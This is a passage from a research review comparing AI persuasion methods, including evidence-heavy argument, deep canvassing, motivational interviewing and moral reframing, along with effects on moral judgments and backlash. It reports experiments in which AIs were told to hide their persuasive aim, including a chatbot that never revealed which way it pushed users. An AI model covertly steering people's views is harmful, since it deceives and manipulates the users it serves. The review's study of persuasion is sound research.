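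A fourth group wrote down their doubts about an ordinary food belief, such as the idea that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief fell by about as much. Meyer and colleagues took this to mean that reflection weakens beliefs in general. But they had also selected these beliefs for high ratings, so this group's result doesn't show whether reflection or drift caused the fall.

It is hard to say how much drift to expect. In the 2024 conspiracy study, belief in the control groups fell by only 1% to 3%. But those participants had named their own theories, and people may answer less consistently when they rate theories from a list.

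Belief did not change significantly after any task among the third of participants most inclined to see events as the work of conspiracies, or among those who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. The second result is surprising because people who care about accuracy should be more willing to reconsider. Meyer and colleagues suspect that many participants took the question as asking whether their view was correct.

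In the 2024 conspiracy study, direct argument worked even on the participants who believed the most theories. Gradualists expect argument to alienate committed believers, so they might have hoped that questions would get better results with this group. The two studies measured commitment differently, so the comparison is only rough, but it doesn't support the idea that questions can persuade people when arguments can't.

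A chatbot that only asks questions has few opportunities to state false facts, which is an advantage of this method. But if reflection weakens beliefs in general, it will weaken true ones too.

### Kinder conversations between opponents

In the experiments so far, participants talked with the AI. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it could help two people who disagreed talk to each other. In October 2022, the study paired 1,574 participants so that supporters of stricter American gun laws talked with people who thought the laws were about right or too strict. In some pairs, GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, offered one person three new versions of a message before they sent it. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that their view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. None was meant to change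 the writer's position.

People using the assistant accepted about two-thirds of its suggestions. Their partners, who received the reworded messages, rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. The partners also scored about 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect people who disagreed with them about guns, and about 6 points higher if the conversation lasted long enough for all four planned suggestions. The users did not enjoy the conversation more, but they too became more willing to respect their opponents.

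Views on gun laws shifted slightly in all the conversations, and the assistant did not increase the shift. Argyle and colleagues had predicted this and welcomed it, because they wanted to improve political conversations without pushing people towards a position. Nearly three months later, the increase in respect had disappeared.

Together with the listening experiment, this suggests that feeling heard changes how people see the person they are talking to, and perhaps their opponents in general, but not what they think about the issue. An AI that only listened well would therefore be of little use to a persuader, though it might be enough for someone trying to calm an argument between neighbours.

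Other researchers have used AI to improve relations between groups rather than to win a policy argument. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that talking with a chatbot that represented the other party made people less hostile towards that party. A risk is that the model may caricature the people it is supposed to represent. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, had GPT-4o talk with Americans about their relationship to Latino immigrants, emphasising either an identity that both groups shared or their separate ones. The conversations could weaken the sense of "us" and "them", but thinking differently about immigrants did not reliably lead people to act differently. *Taming Toxic Talk* describes chatbots that talked with people who had posted abusive comments online. Many were willing to talk,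 and some reflected on what they had written, but the evidence that the conversations reduced abuse was mixed.

Stories are the main exception to this pattern, since they changed policy views as well as feelings in both the human and AI experiments. The changes were small, and the stories often came with arguments. But a story about one immigrant's life, like evidence, also gives the listener something new to consider, which a sympathetic question does not.

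## Which approach changes opinions more when one study tests both?

Separate studies of direct argument and deep canvassing don't show which works better, because they differed in almost everything else. The effect of direct argument in the first conspiracy experiment, about 17 points, is among the largest so far, while the effect of deep canvassing on voters at their doorsteps, roughly two points, is among the smallest. But the conspiracy researchers recruited only believers and took the second rating within minutes. The canvassers visited voters who had not agreed to talk to anyone, and asked them days later about prejudice as well as policy.

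Comparing approaches across studies can mislead because the studies may also differ in their participants and models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the average effect was 9.4 points across all participants but 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the AI's position. Recruiting only those opponents would have made the measured effect of the same AI about 60% larger. The choice of model mattered even more, since the smallest model moved people by 1.2 points and the best by 11.8. By comparison, the best and worst persuasion strategies were about four points apart.

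### Eight strategies in one experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* avoided this problem by assigning the strategy at random. Every AI received the same opening instructions, which were to persuade the user to support a particular position, keep that goal secret, and say hello "and then start persuading". Each AI also received one of eight strategies. The last column shows how much more or less each strategy moved opinions than the basic strategy did, averaged over all three studies.

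| Strategy | Instructions to the AI | Difference from basic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with strong evidence that the person is unlikely to know, and cite studies and experts | +2.29 |
| Mixed | Switch freely among the other strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut every objection | +1.26 |
| Social norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 |
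| Basic | Be as persuasive as you can | 0 |
| Storytelling | Tell an emotional story about someone and invite the person to share their own | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the person's moral values and show that the position serves them | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions, reflect the answers back, and only then give evidence | −1.53 |

The information instructions come closest to direct argument, and the deep canvassing instructions come closest to gradual engagement. The information instructions ended with a reminder that the AI's main tool was "new, relevant information presented clearly and authoritatively". In the deep canvassing instructions, the main tool was "creating space for self-reflection and genuine dialogue".

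Compared with the control group, the information strategy moved opinions by 10.60 points and the basic strategy by 8.34. Deep canvassing moved them 1.53 points less than the basic strategy, or about 6.8 points. The AI that listened first therefore still had nearly two-thirds of the effect of the AI that led with evidence. Each strategy had about 10,000 conversations, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between these two, or even the smaller shortfall of moral reframing.

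The experiment had four rounds of conversations, two in the first study and one in each of the others. In all four, information changed opinions more than the basic strategy did, and deep canvassing changed them less, though deep canvassing's shortfall was statistically clear in only two. That shortfall was largest in the last round, which used only advanced commercial models. In that round, information was 2.8 points above basic and deep canvassing was 3.5 points below, a gap of 6.3 points.

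The newer models also seemed to benefit more from the instruction to use evidence. The information strategy moved people 1.9 points further than the other strategies with the older of two GPT-4o versions, 3.5 points further with the newer version, and 5.0 points further with GPT-4.5. All these models date from May 2025 or earlier. A current model might be better at arguing, but also at listening.

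The mixed strategy, which let the AI choose its methods, changed opinions by about a point less than the information strategy and produced far fewer factual claims. An AI that could identify the most effective method would have argued from evidence most of the time and matched the information strategy. Either the models were bad at predicting what persuades people, or they used weaker methods because the instructions described those methods at length.

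People did stay longer with the deep canvassing AI. They could leave after two turns and had to stop at ten. In the first round, they wrote an average of 7.7 messages to the deep canvassing AI, 6.7 to the information AI and 6.2 to the debating AI. This may only be because questions invite replies. But outside a paid survey, where people can close the window at any time, an extra message or two could help a persuader.

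### What each additional claim is worth

The researchers explain the ranking mainly by information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. They had GPT-4o count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts correlated strongly (0.87) with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

They then compared the average number of claims under each strategy with the average opinion afterwards. The correlation was 0.77, but because there were only eight strategies to compare, the 95% interval ran from 0.09, almost no relationship, to 0.99, an almost perfect one. The strength of the link is therefore very uncertain. The estimated slope is more precise. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38.

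If one AI makes 5 claims in a conversation and another makes 20, the predicted difference is 15 × 0.30 = 4.5 points, or about 3.5 to 5.7 points using the ends of the interval. That is large for these experiments, but the calculation works only if the claims themselves change people's minds.

The researchers randomised the strategies, not the number of claims, so random assignment doesn't guarantee that the number of claims caused the difference in persuasion. Each strategy changed several things at once. For the information strategy, the researchers also told the AI to start with its best evidence, explain complicated points simply, anticipate misconceptions and build a logical case. An AI that did all of this with six well-chosen facts might have been just as persuasive.

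The last round of conversations gives a rough check. The third column below shows each strategy's number of claims minus the basic strategy's 4.3, multiplied by 0.30 points.

| Strategy | Claims per conversation | Predicted difference from basic | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +5.2 | +2.8 |
| Debate | 12.8 | +2.5 | +1.2 |
| Mixed | 12.4 | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| Social norms | 12.0 | +2.3 | −0.9 |
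| Storytelling | 6.9 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −0.6 | −3.5 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −0.7 | −1.8 |

The social norms strategy produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic strategy but was slightly less persuasive, which is the clearest problem for the idea that persuasion depends on claims. Many of those claims were presumably about how many people agreed with the position, which gives a listener less reason to change their mind than evidence about the policy's effects.

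Every strategy also did worse than predicted, so the basic AI was more persuasive than its four claims can explain. The theory fits better with the basic strategy left out. The difference in claims between information and deep canvassing predicts a gap of 5.8 points, and the actual gap was 6.3. A shortage of facts could therefore explain why deep canvassing lost to the information strategy, but not why it did so much worse than the basic AI, which made only two more claims. Spending the early turns on questions seems to have made deep canvassing less persuasive in some other way.

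Other results from the experiment also suggest that the content of the claims matters more than their number. Having a second model choose the most persuasive of several draft replies raised the open models' persuasive effect by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about a third of a point at the estimated rate. When told to use information, xAI's Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved them by 15.5.

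Across all their conditions, the researchers estimated that information density could account for 44% of the variation in persuasion, or 75% among the models that companies had already refined for commercial use. Strategies also tended to be more persuasive when people reported learning more from them, with a correlation of 0.90. This supports the idea that new information matters, although people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say that they learned something.

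The number of claims is probably a rough sign that the AI had good reasons to offer. This would also fit the finding in *Just the facts* that the AI with short replies succeeded.

### Interviewing people instead of arguing with them

The deep canvassing AI was still supposed to give evidence eventually. Motivational interviewing is a purer form of gradual engagement because the interviewer leads people to state their own reasons for change. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with open argument in two experiments on Americans in May 2024. The first, with 1,862 people, was about immigration. The second, with 1,819, was about whether schools should restrict teachers from bringing their own political and social views into the classroom.

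GPT-4 tried to move each person away from the view they had started with, in one of four ways:

| Approach | What the AI did |
|---|---|
| Generic message | Wrote a single persuasive message without knowing anything about the reader |
| Microtargeted message | Wrote a single message fitted to the reader's age, religion, party and other details |
| Direct argument | Argued its case over six turns, using the same details |
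| Motivational interview | Asked questions and reflected the answers back over six turns, using the same details but no new arguments |

One control group read a message and the other had a conversation about board games. People with neutral views in the schools experiment heard one side or the other at random. A programming error in the immigration experiment meant that all the neutral participants heard the case for more immigration, but the researchers report that this did not affect the results.

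Argyle and colleagues had predicted that each approach in the table would be more effective than the one before it, with the motivational interview the most effective. Their reasoning was close to Catharine Beecher's. People who hear evidence against a view they care about tend to look for counterarguments, and discussion could make them do so even more. Motivational interviewing, which has a good record in therapy, gives people nothing to argue against because it lets them find the reasons in their own experience.

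The prediction failed. The microtargeted message did about as well as the generic one, which fits the small gain from personalisation in the British experiments. The direct argument had a similar effect, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. The significant effects were about 2.5 to 4 points, and the interview had no significant effect in the immigration experiment. Results were similar when people said how likely they would be to vote for a candidate who held the position the AI had argued for.

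An analysis of the AI's wording suggests why the interviews did poorly. In the other three approaches, text arguing for a liberal position differed clearly from text arguing for a conservative one. In the interviews, the two were hard to tell apart because the AI introduced no arguments and mostly responded to what people brought up. This approach may suit therapy better than politics. Someone who drinks too much often has their own reasons to stop, whereas someone who wants less immigration may never have seen much reason to want more.

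The experiments can't show precisely how much worse the interviews were. Each group had only about 300 people, and a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another don't prove that the two differ. The researchers estimated that they could reliably detect differences between approaches of more than about 1.5 points. They would very likely have seen it if motivational interviewing had been far better than argument, as the theory implied, but they could have missed a small advantage or disadvantage.

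They also checked whether the best approach depended on people's initial views, for example whether gentle questions worked better on conservatives than on liberals, or on people with a firm position than on neutral ones. They found no significant differences between the approaches within any of these groups, but some groups had only about 50 people for each approach, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

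The researchers also tested whether each approach made people more respectful towards their opponents, by asking participants whether people who disagreed with them on the issue were reasonable and deserved respect. In the immigration experiment, no approach significantly improved these attitudes, even where opinions had moved closer together. In the schools experiment, both conversations improved them, but neither message did. Since one of those conversations was the direct argument, a gentle manner was not necessary. Argyle and colleagues suggest that the subject may explain the improvement, since the AI often argued for tolerance of different views when discussing schools.

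### Does having a conversation help?

Argyle and colleagues found that six turns of argument were no more persuasive than one generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that a conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message. These results may be compatible, though they seem to conflict.

One reason is sample size. The effects in the American experiments were around three points, so a 50% increase would be about 1.5 points, roughly the smallest difference the researchers could detect. In the British comparison with GPT-4o, 1,503 people read a message and 6,686 had a conversation, which was enough people to measure a difference of that size.

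The British conversations were also longer, averaging nine minutes, whereas even the longest of the American treatments took only a few minutes. The American researchers told GPT-4 to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, which may have limited how much evidence it used. If conversation helps mainly by letting the AI give more good reasons, six short turns of everyday argument might be little more persuasive than a well-written message.

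The advantage of conversation may also be temporary. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* reports in its supplementary tables that GPT-4o's conversations changed opinions by 2.9 points more than its messages immediately afterwards, but this lead shrank by 2.8 points over the next month. The estimate of the decline is imprecise, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.2 points, so some of the lead may have survived. If that estimate is right, people who had discussed an issue with the AI for nine minutes had about the same opinions a month later as people who had read a few paragraphs.

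### How much this counts against gentle methods

In both projects, the gentlest approach did worst or close to it. The projects used different models, countries and issues, which makes the pattern more convincing. But the AIs may not have practised the methods well enough for the results to count against the methods themselves.

The deep canvassing instruction left out much of what human deep canvassers do. It told the AI to listen, reflect and validate, but mentioned anecdotes only in passing and never told it to ask for a story in return. In the experiment that tested listening and stories separately with human canvassers, stories changed opinions and listening added nothing, so the instruction kept mainly the part that had not worked. A separate storytelling strategy did use stories, but it required the AI to describe someone it had supposedly spoken to online, which it presumably made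 up. No strategy combined careful listening with a true story about a real person.

The shared opening instructions may have put the deep canvassing AI at a further disadvantage. Telling an AI to say hello and "then start persuading" conflicts with a strategy of listening first. Participants could also leave after two turns, when the deep canvassing AI might have only asked questions but an AI that led with its evidence would have made its best points.

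*The Levers of Political Persuasion* gives two reasons to interpret the ranking cautiously. People may find an AI less empathetic than a human, which would particularly disadvantage listening and storytelling, and the results apply only to these methods as the tested models carried them out.

The choice of topics probably also favoured evidence. The 707 positions were about policy, and the ten used in the first round included high-speed rail, tax breaks for private schools, and whether to pay for expensive Alzheimer's drugs. Canvassers, by contrast, developed their method to reduce prejudice against groups such as immigrants and transgender people. Facts can address a voter's doubts about whether a rail line is worth the money, but hearing about someone's train journey may not help much. The British topics included immigration, and Argyle and colleagues devoted an experiment to it, but both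 projects asked about policy rather than feelings towards immigrants.

Timing could matter more than any of this, because the comparison of strategies used ratings taken straight after the conversation. If 40% of the information strategy's 10.6-point effect lasted a month, in line with the experiment's overall persistence, 4.2 points would remain. Deep canvassing, which started at 6.8 points, would match that if 62% of its effect lasted. Human canvassers kept about 70% of their effect on policy views over several months, though that figure may be too high because their first survey came late. There is no direct evidence that the effects of an AI's gentler conversations last longer, but a moderate difference in persistence would erase the information strategy's lead.

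The best strategy may also depend on the persuader's goal. The petition experiments showed that the arguments that change the most opinions may not get the most signatures, so a campaign that already has public opinion on its side might choose a different strategy from one that does not.

These experiments compare ways of persuading, so they don't show what happens when an AI listens without trying to change anyone's mind. In the British experiments, the AI using direct argument stated its case plainly, but the researchers had told it to hide that it was trying to persuade, as they did for every strategy. An honest advocate would disclose this at the start. In *Just the facts*, disclosure reduced the effect on conspiracy beliefs by an estimated 1.8 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If disclosure reduced the effect by as much in a policy conversation, it would remove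 most of the information strategy's advantage over the basic one.

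## Do moral convictions yield to AI argument, or harden against it?

Most of the opinions in the experiments so far were about what is true or what a government should do. Moral views might be harder to change. Evidence can count for or against a rail line, but no fact shows by itself that eating animals is wrong. People may also see their view on that question as part of who they are. Gradualists often go further and claim that arguing openly against such a conviction makes people hold it more firmly.

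### Three kinds of change

An AI that argued against eating meat could change three different things:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A factual belief | Pigs feel pain and fear much as dogs do |
| A policy preference | The government should ban small cages for farm animals |
| A moral judgment | It is wrong to kill a pig for food when other food is available |

Factual beliefs, policy views and moral judgments can each change without the others. Someone could learn how much pigs suffer in cages, support a ban on the cages, and still see nothing wrong with eating bacon. A vegetarian who thinks killing pigs is wrong might oppose the ban because they distrust government. A moral judgment may also rest on a principle, such as that an animal's suffering matters as much as a person's. A change in that principle would affect someone's views on medical research and pest control as well as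 food.

The best-known AI experiments measured the first two kinds of change. Costello and colleagues measured factual beliefs about conspiracies, while the large British experiments and those of Argyle and colleagues measured policy preferences. The election experiments asked about candidates. The deep canvassing studies come closer to morality, but their measures combined policy views with feelings towards a group. An AI that moves people nine points on a policy may have changed only their beliefs about what the policy would do.

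The evidence from AI conversations about meat itself is limited. Karakaş and Jaeger (2024), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, had 101 people have a short, open-ended conversation with ChatGPT-4o. Afterwards, participants reported a weaker commitment to eating meat and less belief in common justifications for it. Those justifications may mix facts with values, and the weaker commitment could reflect worries about health or the climate as easily as a new view of animals.

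A change in someone's attitude towards meat is weak evidence that their diet has changed. In *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab reviewed the most rigorous randomised trials and concluded that no persuasive message is a well-validated way of getting people to consume fewer animal products. Trials that targeted only red and processed meat had more success, but people who replace beef with chicken may cause more animals to suffer.

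### ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem

Philosophers use sacrificial dilemmas to study the conflict between obeying moral rules and producing the best outcome. In the "switch" version of the trolley problem, a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the "bridge" version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the stranger.

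For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answer depended on how they worded the question. They kept three answers in favour and three against, then randomly assigned Americans to read one before judging one such dilemma. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from "a moral advisor".

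The advice changed judgments in both dilemmas, and in the bridge dilemma it reversed the majority view. It was about as effective when attributed to ChatGPT as when attributed to the adviser. Of the participants, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without advice, but the judgments participants claimed they would have made still leaned towards the advice they had read.

This experiment has several weaknesses. Participants read a fixed text and could not reply, and the researchers did not survey them again. There was no control group that read no advice, so the effect is the difference between people advised in opposite directions, which is larger than the effect of either piece of advice alone. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. People may misremember advice as agreeing with what they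 decided, in which case this exclusion would have removed many of those who rejected the advice and inflated the effect.

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's answers to these two dilemmas have since become more utilitarian (more concerned with the total outcome) from one version to the next.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets with AI advisers, moral judgments again proved malleable. But the advice was fixed, and the cadets faced only one kind of trade-off, between options that differed only in their expected outcomes. A cadet who changed their choice had not necessarily changed a moral principle. The researchers suggest giving people repeated advice on many dilemmas to see whether they eventually adopt the adviser's outlook.

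### Twenty dilemmas with a principled AI

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to that suggestion. They set up one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules (deontology) and another to reason from overall welfare (utilitarianism). In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two AIs and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

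The researchers used ten dilemmas in which a harmful act brings a large benefit and ten in which the benefit is small. They needed both kinds to separate utilitarian from deontological leanings, because someone might accept harm out of concern for the outcome or out of indifference to the rule against it. Someone guided purely by outcomes refuses only when the benefit is small, whereas someone guided purely by rules refuses in both cases. The utilitarian score is the refusal rate when the benefit is small minus the refusal rate when it is large. The deontological score is the refusal rate when the benefit is large, divided by one minus the utilitarian score. For example, a person who refuses nine of the ten harms with a small benefit and five of the ten with a large benefit has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.83.

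The two groups had almost identical scores at the start. These are the differences between them afterwards:

| Score | Right after the discussion (d) | Two weeks later (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological, higher with the rule-based AI | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian, higher with the outcome-based AI | 0.98 | 0.73 |

After two weeks, about 59% of the deontological difference and 74% of the utilitarian one remained. Lyu and colleagues call this slight decay and say that people had internalised the AI's arguments. The claim about internalisation is too strong, because the final test used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed with the AI. Someone who remembered deciding not to push the stranger could give the same answer later without having adopted any general principle. New dilemmas would have been a better test. About a fifth of those recruited also did not complete all three stages.

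The second study had 274 American participants and a control group that judged the dilemmas without an AI. Compared with that group, people who talked with the rule-based AI had higher deontological scores (d = 0.77) and lower utilitarian scores (d = −0.75). The outcome-based AI raised utilitarian scores (d = 0.67) and left deontological scores about the same.

Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the AIs had not mentioned. The researchers estimated that the change in deontological scores lowered agreement with abortion freedom by 0.52 points (interval 0.23 to 0.88) and with legal euthanasia by 0.22 points (0.01 to 0.49). For the death penalty, people became less likely to say they would vote in favour, but their agreement did not clearly change. Support also fell for policies as different as mandatory vaccination and harsher interrogation of terrorists. The researchers suggest that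 people who focus on not breaking moral rules become wary of any new policy that might do harm.

These estimates are less secure than the changes in the moral scores. Participants were randomly assigned to an AI, but the link between their deontological scores and their policy views is a correlation. People who already opposed abortion may have scored higher on deontology for reasons unrelated to the AI. The estimates also cover only the part of the difference in policy support between the groups that supposedly came from the AI's effect on this score. The study had no follow-up survey.

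The outcome-based AI made people more utilitarian but had no such indirect effect on any of the 11 policies. Someone who adopts the principle of doing the most good must still decide whether, for example, a gun restriction would do good. This is another reason not to infer a change in moral views from a change in policy views, or the reverse.

### A gentle AI and a misleading follow-up

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* tested a much gentler approach. Fifty-three people recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts were fairly mild, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes, about the act in half the cases and about a neutral subject in the rest.

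The persuasive chatbot had instructions to act as an empathetic, neutral coach who asked questions, offered small comparisons and never revealed which way it was pushing. It encouraged leniency if someone had rated an act above 5 and severity if they had rated it below 5.

Ratings that began high fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and ratings that began low rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later the averages were 6.8 and 4.7. The effect seems to have kept growing after the conversation ended, which the researchers present as a sign that AI persuasion can last.

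Regression to the mean is a more likely explanation for at least part of that growth. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, so regression and persuasion look the same in the ratings. The neutral group's average does not reveal the regression, because falling high ratings and rising low ratings cancel out. The study's persuasion index has the same problem.

The researchers did run a better check, comparing high ratings only with high ratings and low only with low. Right after the conversation, the persuaded ratings had changed significantly more than the neutral ones in both directions, so the immediate effect is probably real. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell while the persuaded ones held steady. This suggests that the effect of persuasion was shrinking, because people who were never persuaded were catching up, but *Brief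 chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* treats it as proof that the persuasion lasted.

Opinions about punishment were harder to change. The chatbot shifted them modestly at first, but the difference from the neutral condition had disappeared after two weeks. The chatbot's instructions were about how immoral the act was, not how it should be punished, and people can judge an act less wrong without wanting a lighter penalty.

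Both reasoned advice and gentle questioning have changed moral judgments in the short term, but none of these experiments compared the two. All of them used trolley problems, invented dilemmas or minor misconduct, which probably don't involve convictions that most people have held for years. The resistance that gradualists predict should be strongest on those convictions.

### The backlash argument, step by step

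Suppose an AI tells a cattle farmer that eating meat is wrong. According to the backlash argument, the farmer hears an attack on his family and way of life. He defends himself by thinking of replies, for example that humans have always eaten meat, and rehearsing them makes him more certain of his view. The argument for gradualism depends on every step. If he feels attacked but thinks of no replies, or thinks of replies without becoming more certain, direct argument has not backfired.

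#### Does a challenge threaten identity?

Thinking about which group they belong to can push people's opinions apart. In *Us vs Them* (2026), Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini surveyed 12,960 Americans and drew some people's attention to an economic or cultural conflict without giving them any news about it. Disagreement on a range of political issues rose by 8% to 35%.

That is a reason to avoid opening an argument with "people like you", but it doesn't show that challenging one opinion makes people think about their group. An AI might also seem less threatening than a human opponent. Lyu and colleagues note that people resist moral persuasion partly because they suspect the speaker of hidden motives, and often assume a machine has none. But people may also dismiss moral advice from something that cannot feel. The experiments on moral judgment did not measure threat, so this is the least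 tested step.

#### Does it produce counter-argument?

In *Confronting Core Issues* (2024), Velez and Liu asked Americans to name an issue they cared deeply about and state their position on it. GPT-3 or a slightly later version then wrote arguments about that position. Participants named 66 topics, with abortion and healthcare among the most common. In the second experiment, 76% had held their view for more than four years. The researchers did not ask whether participants saw these views as moral, but the views are much closer to real convictions than opinions about trolley problems.

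In the first experiment, 1,782 people read four short points supporting their view, four opposing it, or two of each, and wrote their thoughts. As the theory predicts, people argued back more when challenged. Disparaging replies made up 9% of responses among those who read only supporting points and 25% among those who read only opposing ones. People also spent longer on the arguments they disagreed with. The second experiment found the same pattern, and participants also rated arguments for their own side as stronger, especially on the issue they cared about most.

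#### Does counter-argument strengthen the view?

| Experiment | People | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1,782 and 1,137 | Short, neutral points | No hardening, and slightly less certainty in some groups |
| 3 | About 2,000 recruited | One passionate but civil paragraph | Agreement with their own position fell by 0.51 points on a 7-point scale |
| 4 | 2,017 | One angry paragraph | Extremity rose by 0.18 points, willingness to defend the view by 0.19 |
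| 5 | 1,922 in all | One civil paragraph | Extremity did not clearly change (+0.09), willingness to defend the view fell by 0.22 |
| 5 | 1,922 in all | One angry paragraph | Extremity rose by 0.20, willingness to defend the view did not change (−0.02) |

"Extremity" here means willingness to make sacrifices for the position, and "willingness to defend the view" covers situations such as a public interview or a campus speech. The comparison group in experiments 3 to 5 read an unrelated text.

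People who read civil arguments against their view came up with objections but did not become more committed to it. In experiment 3, they became less committed. Those who knew the most about politics moderated their views the most, though according to the theory they should be the best at defending them. For civil messages, these results contradict the last step of the backlash argument, that coming up with objections makes people more committed to their view.

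The angry messages called a position "absolutely absurd" and, in one reply to a supporter of free college, told people to stop expecting handouts. Experiment 4 found that these messages hardened views on both measures, but experiment 5 found this on only one. On that measure, the civil message also had a small positive estimate. The gap between the two messages was 0.11 points, too small relative to the uncertainty to show that only anger makes people more extreme.

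The measures in the first three experiments were also poorly suited to detecting hardening. In experiment 1, people's average starting certainty was 97 out of 100, and 71% gave the maximum, so certainty could fall a lot but could hardly rise. Velez and Liu developed the two newer measures for this reason, which makes experiment 5 the fairest test of civil argument. It shows no sign that civil argument makes people more willing to defend their views, but it doesn't rule out a small rise in extremity.

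The angry messages did sometimes strengthen people's views, which partly supports Catharine Beecher's warning about rebuke. But plain disagreement, which immediatists also wanted, did not have the same effect. Hardening need not involve identity either. Velez and Liu suggest that people may simply respond to aggression with aggression. Someone who has just read an insult may be more eager to make a speech on the subject without believing in the position any more strongly.

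Participants in these experiments read one or more written arguments and could not reply to the AI. The researchers measured reactions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the hardening lasted after the irritation faded.

### Disliking the conversation

A person can dislike being argued with and still change their mind. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2024) measured both reactions in *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups*, using conversations from late 2021 and early 2022. They assigned the 3,290 valid participants to discuss climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement with GPT-3, usually for about eight turns. They did not instruct the AI to persuade anyone.

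The researchers compared the quarter of participants who were least supportive of climate science or the movement with everyone else. All figures are differences on scales from 1 to 5:

| Sceptics compared with others | Climate change | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the conversation | −0.42 | −0.54 |
| Wish to continue it | −0.61 | −0.91 |
| Willingness to recommend the chatbot | −0.69 | −0.94 |
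| Movement towards support | +0.20 | +0.12 |

The sceptics liked the chatbot much less than other people did, yet they moved further towards the view they had doubted, so their low ratings don't show that they rejected everything it said. They may also have disliked it for reasons other than disagreement. GPT-3 used less positive language with them, and some participants complained that it was repetitive.

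The movement is harder to interpret. Everyone talked with the AI, and the researchers identified the sceptics by their first answers, so regression to the mean could explain some of it. In a bell-shaped distribution, the lowest quarter averages about 1.7 standard deviations below the rest. If two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.87, as in the example near the start, regression alone would close 13% of that gap, or 0.22 standard deviations. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.8 points, that is 0.18 points, about as much as the study found. People who already supported the cause also had less room to move up.

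In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*, Kaiping Chen explains that GPT-3 tended to tell climate sceptics they were wrong and to offer evidence. With people who did not support Black Lives Matter, it was more likely to say that it and the user disagreed and should not discuss the subject. Refusing to discuss a subject is unlikely to persuade someone, so the extra movement among opponents of Black Lives Matter looks even more like drift. The larger movement among climate sceptics may include some real persuasion.

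The study is still evidence against a strong backlash. Drift of a fifth of a point could have hidden a small backlash among the sceptics who met direct disagreement, but it would not have hidden a large one.

### Hardening that an average can hide

Convictions can soften on average while some people's harden. If four-fifths of a group soften by five points and the rest harden by five, the average softens by three. Researchers who found no backlash on average could therefore have missed one among the people gradualists worry about most.

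Researchers who look for such people after the experiment can be misled by chance, since checking 20 subgroups should turn up about one significant result even if there is no real effect. Velez and Liu recount a 2010 study in which Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that corrections about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq could strengthen the false belief. In one of its experiments, this happened only among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important issue, a group the researchers identified afterwards. Later researchers tested 52 issues on more than 10,000 people and could not reproduce the effect.

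Velez and Liu's approach was better: they asked everyone about their most important issue, so the whole sample consisted of the people most likely to harden. The civil paragraph in experiment 3 still weakened commitment in every subgroup they examined. The conspiracy experiments had similar results. The people most invested in a theory moved less than others after direct argument, and Meyer and colleagues' questioning chatbot left the most conspiracy-minded people unmoved. Both groups resisted persuasion, but neither showed backlash, which would have meant moving further away from the position being argued.

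In *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025), language models played both the persuader and the listener, and something like a backlash appeared. A listener designed to be hard to persuade became less willing to cut back on meat over the first few rounds, then more willing after about the third. If people behaved like this, a short conversation could make them more resistant, and a longer one would undo that effect. But no human took part, and the pattern may only reflect what a model has learned about how stubborn people are supposed to talk.

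Detecting hardening in a small subgroup would take a very large experiment. The earlier sample-size example needed about 710 people per group to detect a three-point hardening. If only one person in ten is prone to harden, and the researchers can identify those people beforehand, they would need to recruit about 7,100 people per group to include 710 of them.

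## Does change build up through small steps and repeated conversations?

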